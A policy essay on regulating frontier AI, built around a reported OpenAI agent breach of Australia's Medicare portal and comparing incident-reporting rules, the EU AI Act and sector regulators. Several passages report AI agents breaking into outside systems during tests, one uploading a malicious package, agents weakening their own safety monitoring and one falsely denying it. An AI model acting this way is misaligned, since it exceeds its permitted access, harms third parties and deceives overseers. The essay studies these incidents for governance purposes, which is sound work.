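Services Australia may get a new power to make other organisations quickly disclose breaches involving government identifiers, iTnews reports in *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. That would help if, say, an insurer lost its customers' Medicare numbers. In June, though, Services Australia was the victim, and the company with the information was the intruder's developer.

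Health regulators had even less legal basis to act. The TGA's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), an Australian government review, lists privacy law, consumer law, therapeutic goods law and the regulation of health practitioners as national frameworks that affect AI in health care. OpenAI's agent treated no patients, and nobody was selling it as a medical product. The incident's only connection to health was the subject of the website.

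Cyber-security agencies came closest. Services Australia could fix its own portal, and the government ordered departments to review outdated computer systems. But these measures applied to possible victims. Australia's critical-infrastructure law also requires the victim to report. The operator of an important asset must report a serious cyber incident, in some cases within 12 hours of becoming aware of it. Lawmakers had no reason to expect a report from the attacker's side, since criminals rarely identify themselves. But in this case, a well-known company was responsible for the attacker and was willing to talk.

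Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access applies to a person who intends to access restricted data and knows that the access is unauthorised. Police may find this offence hard to apply because an AI agent is not a legal person and OpenAI has said the incident was unintentional, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites Reuters.

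A court can attribute intention to a company that tacitly permitted an offence, including through its corporate culture. A prosecutor would have to prove that OpenAI tacitly permitted the breach, which it seems to have discovered weeks afterwards. Several Australian AI experts wanted a prosecution anyway. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked in November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

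The government's review suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it by developing a model that engages in harmful conduct and failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would no longer need to prove that anyone intended a break-in, so a trial would probably depend on what counts as reasonable steps. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said a company should never be able to argue that it "didn't know the computer was loaded". The offence might make developers more careful, but the police could use it only after the harm had happened.

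The department carried out its review with the cyber-security coordinator, the Office of AI, the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. None of them appears to have had the power to make OpenAI stop a training run or submit a model for testing. OpenAI cooperated without an order. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of parliament and described new internal measures. The government has since promised a dedicated AI safety regulator.

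### Break-ins during developers' own tests

OpenAI's agent was supposed to be doing research. In other cases, developers were testing how well their models could hack, so they intended the models to attack something, but not a real company.

Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models broke into outside systems, and one of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

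These incidents had two causes that call for different kinds of oversight. A safety inspector with no special knowledge of AI could check whether a test computer has an internet connection. But someone would have to study the model to find out whether it will ignore signs that it is harming a real company.

Other developers had similar incidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a company's systems during a test, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed the same about Gemini, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

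The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also recorded nineteen unauthorised actions in ten evaluation runs, although the count does not show how serious each one was. The institute could publish an account of them but could not order developers to change their models.

A company that finds an AI agent in its systems can call the police or sue the developer. Criminal law may not help much, since the main American computer-fraud statute and the Australian offence generally require intentional access. A bank may also have to tell its supervisor, and a hospital may have to tell a health or privacy authority. If one developer's mistake affects several companies, different regulators could therefore receive reports of what look like unrelated break-ins.

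### Harm before any product exists

No bank, hospital or other customer was using OpenAI's agent when it entered the Medicare portal, and there was no product for a sector regulator to approve.

The agent's actions also determined which sector was harmed. It went to health websites because its task was about medical spending, but an agent with a task about mortgage rates might have gone to a bank. No regulator could have known beforehand that its field would be affected.

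Sector regulation suits autonomy risk less well than biological uplift, because there are fewer chances to intervene. DNA synthesis companies and biosafety inspectors have a chance to stop someone who got dangerous advice from a chatbot, but an agent with an internet connection can do damage as soon as it finds a weak system. The Medicare breach happened between about four and five in the morning.

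In practice, only OpenAI could have ended the agent's search for data. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare kept the agent out, but the agent then went to a different agency's website. Supporters of regulating AI by its uses can still point out that every break-in depends on a weak system. The review recommends that agencies use less old technology and connect fewer systems to the internet, which would also help against human attackers.

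The UK's proposed cyber-security clause would not fill this gap either, because it applies only when an important organisation uses the model, and a model still in training has no customers. The government evaluators proposed in the draft American SAFE AI Act might catch such behaviour in time.

### Whether EU law exempts research

The European Commission already has powers over developers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into both companies as soon as that month.

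The companies may be able to argue that the AI Act does not cover what happened. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers believe the Act's research exemption applies to this kind of testing.

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of an AI model before the developer places it on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On the lawyers' reading, a developer has no duties under the Act for a model that is still in its laboratory, and a break-in is a matter for the police. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since researchers could try far fewer ideas if every experimental model needed the same paperwork as a finished one.

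The opposite reading starts from the fact that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A model that breaks into a working website is acting in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, and an accidental break-in hardly fits that definition.

Other parts of the Act support the Commission's position better. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling and using it. Their duty to notify the Commission about the computing threshold can begin before release. These duties would achieve little if the Act did not cover anything before a model went on sale. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, a model's life also starts with its main training run, and the developer's later work on it counts as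 part of the same model.

The lawyers can reply that the duties begin only when the developer releases the model, and that the developer must then review how it was made. The two readings therefore differ most over a model that the developer never releases.

Suppose a developer in California runs an experimental agent that breaks into a hospital's computers in Lyon. If the agent is a new version of a model already on sale in the EU, the Commission has a good argument that the Act applies. If the developer trained it separately and never intends to release it, the case for the exemption looks much stronger, even though the hospital's losses would be the same.

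The date of an incident could also matter, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, after OpenAI's agent had breached the portal and Anthropic had made its first disclosures.

Schwab and colleagues report that METR, an outside tester, has a contract to give the Commission's AI Office technical help with its methods for assessing loss-of-control risk. Even good methods will be of limited use if a court decides that the law does not cover the models that most need assessment.

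### Pauses and disclosures that developers chose

While officials were still working out what powers they had, developers decided for themselves when to pause work and what to disclose. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

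*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes what OpenAI has changed. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

OpenAI chose these measures itself, though a regulator might well have ordered the same ones. It also decided when to restart, and it could later relax most of the measures without anyone's permission, at least where no law requires it to follow its published safety framework.

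By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two more recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

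These disclosures deserve some credit, since the Australian government would probably still not know about the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not searched its old records. But the public learned of most cases months after they happened, and nobody outside the company can easily tell how many it left out. PM&C observes that developers can see their models' behaviour better than anyone else and concludes that the government should demand major improvements in how they report incidents.

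### Incident reporting as a chain

Schwab and colleagues treat a duty to report serious incidents as a chain of four elements:

- an addressee, the body that receives the report
- a trigger, the event that has to be reported
- a deadline
- a consequence for failing to report

A duty with a missing element is hard to enforce. For instance, if the law requires a company to report "promptly" but sets no deadline, the report doesn't become late on any particular day.

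Most of the 27 operative reporting provisions in the twenty jurisdictions lack a deadline, a consequence, or both. Six set a definite deadline, and 19 state no consequence. Only three have both: the Brazilian resolution on the courts and two EU provisions based on the AI Act's schedule for high-risk AI systems. None of the three imposes a general duty on developers of frontier models. The EU's separate duty on developers of the most capable models carries fines but requires only that they report "without undue delay".

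Nine of the 27 provisions are addressed to developers. Three of the nine are binding, all from the EU, so developers elsewhere in the sample have no binding duty to report a serious AI incident. In its guidance, Australia asks developers to have a reporting procedure but does not say what should trigger it. Eight jurisdictions have no reporting provision, including Canada, which has a public body to evaluate advanced AI.

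The sample excludes all American and Chinese rules, including California's SB 53. SB 53 still matters a great deal here because it binds several of the main developers, and its chain is complete. The table compares it with the EU's duty on the most capable models and with the voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet that duty.

| | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
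| Addressee | AI Office | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services |
| Trigger | Serious incident, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The same, and serious cyber-security breaches involving the model | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm; also some cases where a model deceives its developer |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 5 days for a cyber-security breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
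| Consequence | Fines | None of its own, but helps show compliance with the Act | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia 29 days later. A 15-day deadline would have expired by 27 August, and a five-day deadline by 17 August. But SB 53 probably did not require a report. Nobody died or was hurt, and reading files on a statistics website is far below the law's threshold for catastrophic harm. Deception counts only if it materially increases the risk of such harm.

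The Code's trigger for cyber-security breaches fits the incident better, but the report would still have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, which has no general duty to warn the Australian government.

Large developers must send California summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries concern the same very severe harms, so a developer could comply fully without mentioning an agent that had entered a foreign government's website.

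Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53 with the EU Act and found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report. This is a serious weakness for autonomy risk because most of the evidence so far consists of small incidents, and the pattern across OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google is more worrying than any one of them. Korea's voluntary guidelines for financial firms are more demanding on this point because they also cover feared incidents.

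Heavier penalties could discourage companies from reporting incidents. India's guidelines deliberately keep the country's proposed national database of AI incidents separate from any punishment, and an Indian financial committee recommends a tolerant approach so that firms come forward early. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old training records, and a company that risks prosecution for what it finds has a reason not to search. A law could encourage reporting by punishing a late report more severely than the incident itself. Australia's proposed offence might discourage it unless courts treat prompt reporting as one of the reasonable steps.

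The Australian review recommends only that the government consider mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by AI agents. It creates no duty and sets no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

### Four definitions of loss of control

Reporting would be easier if governments agreed on what an AI system must not do. Schwab and colleagues use "loss of control" to describe systems that people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down, that resist or get around human oversight, or that repeatedly improve themselves. They found four ways of restricting loss of control. The table lists them and adds how each might apply to the Medicare breach.

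| Source | Restriction | The Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati ethics documents | AI must not hurt or deceive people autonomously | Probably allowed, since nobody is known to have been hurt or deceived |
| New South Wales assessment framework | Limits on self-replication, and a switch that stops the system in real time | A switch would help only if someone noticed the breach as it happened |
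| India's AI governance guidelines | A human must approve critical autonomous actions | Forbidden, if entering a government server counts as critical |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer must not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable | Depends largely on criteria the developer proposed |

No two of these have the same threshold or trigger, so a developer could satisfy one and violate another with the same agent. An international agreement would also have little common wording to build on.

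Duties to check for loss of control in advance are also rare. Eleven of the provisions on risk assessment name it. Five of them, all from the EU, apply before release, and four give the task to public authorities. Only four provisions in the sample call for tests of whether people can stop or override a system. One is in India's guidelines and three are in the New South Wales framework, which also covers signs of deception or self-preservation. The state's agencies must use that framework for their own AI, but it does not apply to OpenAI's training runs or to Services Australia, a federal agency.

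## Whether acting by sector first prepares or delays a general law

Many governments already have most of what they would need to oversee frontier AI, but it is spread across separate public bodies. A testing institute can discover that a model is dangerous but usually cannot order anyone to act. A bank supervisor can give banks orders but has no team that tests models. People who want to build on sector regulators think governments should connect these bodies before creating a new one.

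The best evidence for this view comes from the 144 public bodies that Schwab and colleagues recorded. Governments created only 31 specifically for AI. Another 84 are older bodies that later gained a formal AI mandate, and the other 29 are older bodies whose work affects AI even though they have no such mandate. About 69 of the 144 have full enforcement powers, but only four of those were created for AI: the EU AI Office, two bodies in the UAE, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that has only been proposed in a bill.

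Governments have expanded AI testing faster than their power to act on the results. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating AI, six of them in binding law. Twenty-three set up institutes, testing programmes or similar facilities without requiring anyone to submit to a test. Only the EU's evaluation body can act on its findings, so they suggest that the "shortest distance" to binding rules is to attach consequences to evaluations that governments already carry out. This is an observation about what to do first, and they leave the content of the law to each country.

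Suppose the UK's AI Security Institute finds that hidden text on a web page can make a new model send payments to a stranger. It could tell the Financial Conduct Authority, which could press banks to block the model from customers' accounts until the developer fixes the flaw. Parliament would need to require the institute to share such findings and regulators to respond, but it would not have to create a new agency.

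The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a think tank's position paper, similarly recommends giving the AI Security Institute a legal mandate to share information with sector regulators. It advises against making the AI Security Institute a regulator, because developers might stop trusting it. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*, reports that British officials share this worry, fearing that a new regulator could end the AI Security Institute's early access to American models.

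That worry also applies to the proposal to connect existing bodies. A developer that voluntarily gives the institute access may become more guarded if each finding goes to a body that can punish its customers. Attaching consequences to tests is less risky for a government that can compel access, as the EU can. Warning banks also does nothing about misuse outside banking.

### Leicht's case for governing deployment

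Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that countries without frontier developers should stop trying to control how American and Chinese companies build their models, and should focus instead on how AI enters their own economies and on defending themselves against misuse.

Leicht's argument is partly about power. He expects that if a European rule became a real burden, the developer would ask the US government for help and Europe would back down. He thinks using access to a consumer market to change foreign companies' behaviour works best the first time, while officials can settle technical details without much public attention. The EU managed this with data protection, but AI is now too prominent for the same approach, and Washington is watching for it.

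Leicht also thinks the attempt has drawbacks. A government has limited influence over the United States, and using it on frontier safety leaves less for other national interests. Opponents in the United States can dismiss safety rules as European imports. A government that accepts it cannot control the models has a stronger reason to pay for defences, such as technology that protects against AI-enabled attacks.

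Sector regulators are the obvious bodies to govern AI deployment because they already supervise many of the organisations that deploy it, though Leicht says little about them. Schwab and colleagues reply that most of the countries they studied already work this way. Those countries' rules mainly cover public purchasing, online platforms, and the AI that banks and government departments use.

The disagreement is over whether foreign law can change a model. Schwab and colleagues cite two opposing views. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers extra paperwork, so European standards need not spread. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and making a different model for each market would cost too much. The first view better fits reporting duties, since a developer can write a report for the EU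 alone. The second better fits duties that affect training, since every customer gets the safer model if the developer removes a dangerous capability at that stage.

Leicht accepts that the Code's safety chapter is an effective tool, but doubts that it adds enough to California's law to justify the effort. He predicted that Europe would not enforce a burdensome rule, writing before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The investigations the Commission reportedly plans into OpenAI and Anthropic will test that prediction. His argument also leaves open what the United States and China, where the developers are, should do.

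### How sector rules could help or hinder

Early sector rules could prepare a country for a general law. Regulators learn how AI fails and which questions to ask about it, and legislators can reuse the regulators' reporting channels. A company that answers to several regulators may also ask for one consistent set of rules.

Sector rules could delay a general law rather than prepare for it. After a scandal, ministers can point to a regulator's new guidance and say they have acted. Agencies that have gained work on AI may resist giving it up. Companies may oppose a general law because they would have to pay to replace compliance systems built for the sector rules.

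If sector rules help prepare a general law, we would expect that law to reuse the sector regulators' tools. If they delay one, we would expect ministers to cite existing regulators as a reason not to legislate, and agencies to dispute jurisdiction.

### Six national sequences

| Jurisdiction | Action by sector | Attempt at a general law | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Guidance on medical devices (2017) and finance (2021) | Act passed in December 2024 | In force since January 2026 |
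| United Kingdom | Principles for existing regulators (2023) | Law on the most powerful models promised in July 2024 | Business secretary rejected such a law in December 2026 |
| Australia | Existing regulators, with an online-safety standard (2024) | Mandatory guardrails proposed in September 2024, dropped in December 2025 | Government has promised an AI safety regulator |
| China | Rules on recommendation algorithms (2022), synthetic media and generative AI (2023) | Draft law in the cabinet's plans for 2023 and 2024 | No single act |
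| Brazil | Binding rules for courts and elections | Bill introduced in May 2023, passed by the Senate in December 2024 | Still in committee in July 2026 |
| European Union | Older laws on products and finance | AI Act, in force since August 2024 | Amended in 2026, partly to fit product law |

South Korea is the only one of the six that clearly went from sector guidance to a general AI law. Sector guidance also continued alongside the law. The financial regulator's consolidated AI guidelines are dated 22 January 2026, the same date as the decree that fills in the details of the Act.

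But it is hard to show that the guidance led to the Act. Legislators merged 19 bills, and they wanted to promote the Korean AI industry as well as regulate it. They also left out a channel for reporting serious incidents, which was the most useful thing the financial regulator had to offer. Korean agencies do compete for jurisdiction. In 2020 and 2021, the competition and communications regulators backed rival bills on online platforms, and neither passed.

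The UK government that took office in July 2024 promised to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models, and by September it was drafting a bill. The bill would have made developers' voluntary safety commitments binding and moved the AI Security Institute out of its parent department, according to media reports cited by the Tony Blair Institute. The Tony Blair Institute wanted ministers to strengthen sector regulators at the same time. It noted that the government had allocated £10 million to build up those regulators' AI skills, compared with £400 million for the AI Security Institute to the end of the decade.

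No such law followed. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law. He said that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed one, and that no country could pass one alone. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. The MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain, Constantin reports.

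Reynolds's main reason was fear of losing access to models, not confidence in sector regulators, so the British case is weaker evidence for the delay account than it appears from the dates. His fear has some basis, but a country can lose access without passing any law. Leicht writes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the first list of organisations with access to Claude Mythos 5 included none outside the United States. The US government later used export controls in a dispute with Anthropic, effectively cutting off global access to Claude Fable 5.

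Australia is the strongest evidence that acting by sector first delays a general law. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing and human oversight, and suggested applying them to general-purpose models too. It asked whether to amend sector laws one by one, pass a framework law that would change them together, or write a single AI act. In December 2025 it dropped the plan for separate guardrails and said it would build on existing laws and regulators.

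The government changed direction after the Medicare breach in 2026 and promised a dedicated regulator. The breach seems to have led to this promise, which the earlier consultation had not. The guardrails might not have prevented the breach, because the developer was abroad and had not released the model.

China's experience supports both accounts. Its internet regulator created a registry for recommendation algorithms and reused it for synthetic media and generative AI, so each set of rules made the next easier to write. The cabinet then dropped a draft AI law from its plan for 2025, and that October the legislature instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Targeted rules may have given China the tools for a general law while making one seem less urgent. Chinese regulators had less reason to fight over jurisdiction than British ones would, because the same agency led on most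 of these rules.

Brazil has 18 binding provisions on general-purpose AI in three instruments, more than any other jurisdiction that Schwab and colleagues studied except the EU. These cover crime, courts and elections. The Senate still passed a general bill, which would build on sector regulators and let them set some deadlines for reporting incidents. The lower house has been slow to act, but this need not be because of the sector rules, since similar bills have also stalled in Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, where Schwab and colleagues found no sector instruments.

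The EU passed its general law first but still had to adapt it to sector regulators. The AI Act makes financial supervisors responsible for much of the high-risk AI that banks use. Manufacturers complained that they faced two sets of rules for the same product. The 2026 amendments postponed duties on high-risk AI in regulated products until August 2028 and left machinery law to set the AI requirements for machines. Duties on the developers of general-purpose models overlapped much less with existing rules, since no product law covered training these models.

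### What six cases can prove

Six cases are too few to separate the effect of sector rules from everything else that differs between these countries. South Korea has its own AI industry to promote, the UK fears losing access to American models, and Australia had a breach of a government website. A government may also choose sector regulators because it dislikes general AI laws. The UK had rejected broad AI legislation by 2018, so its early reliance on sector regulators may have resulted from that preference rather than caused the later delay.

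Several countries that started with sector rules also haven't finished work on a general law. Brazil now looks like a case of delay, but it will look like a case of preparation if its lower house passes the bill next year.

What ministers and legislators say, and what they copy from earlier rules, is better evidence of those rules' effect than the order in which the rules and laws were passed. Australia's government cited existing regulators when it dropped the guardrails, and China reused its registry. These cases show that sector rules can delay or prepare a general law. They don't show which effect is more common, or what either country would have done without the earlier rules.

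### Biotechnology after 1986

Two American precedents are old enough to show longer-term results. In June 1986 the White House published a framework for regulating biotechnology that found existing laws largely sufficient. It divided responsibility among existing agencies, mainly the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture for plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for pesticides and some microbes. Companies did not have to wait for a new law from Congress, and regulators could apply what they knew about each kind of product.

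The gaps appeared when products no longer fitted the older laws. The Department of Agriculture's authority over modified crops depended on whether the crops might be connected to plant pests. Many early crops met that condition because companies inserted new genes using a bacterium that attacks plants. In 2011 the department said it could not regulate a modified grass whose developer had used a different method and no genes from plant pests. The grass tolerated a weedkiller, as many regulated crops did. In 2016 it reached a similar conclusion about a gene-edited mushroom.

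Agencies also had to decide which of them would regulate unforeseen products. The FDA initially used its powers over animal drugs to review mosquitoes engineered to reduce wild mosquito populations. In 2017 it clarified that the EPA should regulate such insects as pesticides.

The White House revised the framework in 1992 and 2017, but Congress never replaced it with a general biotechnology law. The Department of Agriculture issued modernised rules in 2020, but a court struck them down in 2024. This history suggests that oversight of a technology can stay divided among agencies for decades, even after the gaps become obvious. The division was not necessarily a mistake, because many products reached the market under it after review by experienced regulators.

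Sector regulators are in a weaker position with frontier AI than with modified crops or medicines. A modified crop or medicine usually has a particular purpose, which indicates which agency is responsible for it, and that agency often has power over its developer. A frontier model has no single purpose, and most sector regulators have little power over the company that developed it.

### A council for financial stability

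Before the 2008 financial crisis, American agencies each supervised part of the financial system, and none was responsible for monitoring threats to the whole system. State regulators oversaw AIG's insurance companies, while a small federal agency oversaw the parent group. Another part of AIG had sold so much protection against losses on mortgage investments that the government rescued the group in September 2008, with an initial loan of $85 billion.

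In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council and an office to collect data for it. The Treasury secretary chairs the council, and most of its other voting members run financial regulators. The council can recommend that a regulator adopt stricter rules, and the regulator must do so or explain in writing within 90 days why not. The council can also place a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if two-thirds of its voting members, including the chair, agree.

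The council had some early success. In 2012 the securities regulator could not find a majority for new rules on money market funds, which had suffered a run in 2008. The council published its own proposals that November, and the regulator adopted reforms in 2014.

The council found it harder to keep using its power over individual companies. In 2013 and 2014 it designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife for supervision by the Federal Reserve. In 2016 MetLife won a court case against its designation, and by the end of 2018 the council had released the other three.

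This precedent suggests that regulators can fill a gap between their jurisdictions if the law gives them shared data and a way to extend their authority. Coordination may also need a statute, which in this case came only after a crisis. Even with a statute, the members can stop using a power they still have.

The financial council could send a company to the Federal Reserve, which already had experienced supervisors and strong powers. A similar council for AI that identified a dangerous developer would have no equivalent body to send it to, at least in the United States and the UK.

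### Ways to connect regulators

The lightest arrangement is a forum in which regulators compare cases and agree on joint advice. Four British regulators, for finance, communications, competition and data protection, already have one. In 2024 their forum began a trial that let a company submit a question concerning several regulators and get a single answer. A forum is cheap and can prevent contradictory advice, but it gives its members no new powers. The Tony Blair Institute also proposes AI officers in each government department, who might notice problems that no regulator covers.

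A government can instead name a lead authority. Brazil's bill would have the data-protection authority coordinate the system while sector regulators keep responsibility for their own fields. A hospital that discovered a dangerous fault in an AI system would then know whom to call, even if the fault had nothing to do with patients. The choice of lead authority matters because a data-protection authority has experience with privacy and automated decisions but would need other experts to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

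Shared incident data would help regulators notice a fault that affects several sectors. Suppose four banks, three hospitals and two telephone companies report in one week that an AI assistant has taken unauthorised actions. If the reports go into one database and include the model and its version, an analyst can see that all nine organisations use the same update. If one regulator collects only the product's name, the analyst may miss the connection.

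The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has proposed 29 criteria for a common reporting format. Schwab and colleagues suggest that countries with weak powers could also share their incident records with the EU AI Office, which can act on them. Their example is Kenya, which has promised a reporting channel but not yet built one. They warn that the better-resourced partner may set the agenda. According to research they cite, the AI Office is short of resources for its existing work.

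None of these links covers an activity that has no regulator. According to Computer Weekly, a 2023 analysis by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that regulators did not comprehensively monitor recruitment and employment, and that education and policing had an uneven network of regulators. Frontier development also lacks a regulator. A central body could cover what sector regulators leave out, but it would need its own legal powers to demand access to a model and act on what it found.

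The UK government intended an earlier central body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, to become independent. It never did, and the Tony Blair Institute thinks this made it less effective. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee now wants the government to explain how existing, proposed and new laws would work together. It recommends combining targeted rules with digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, an international convention and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Sector regulators would keep their work under this plan, but Parliament would still have to pass a law imposing the duty on developers.
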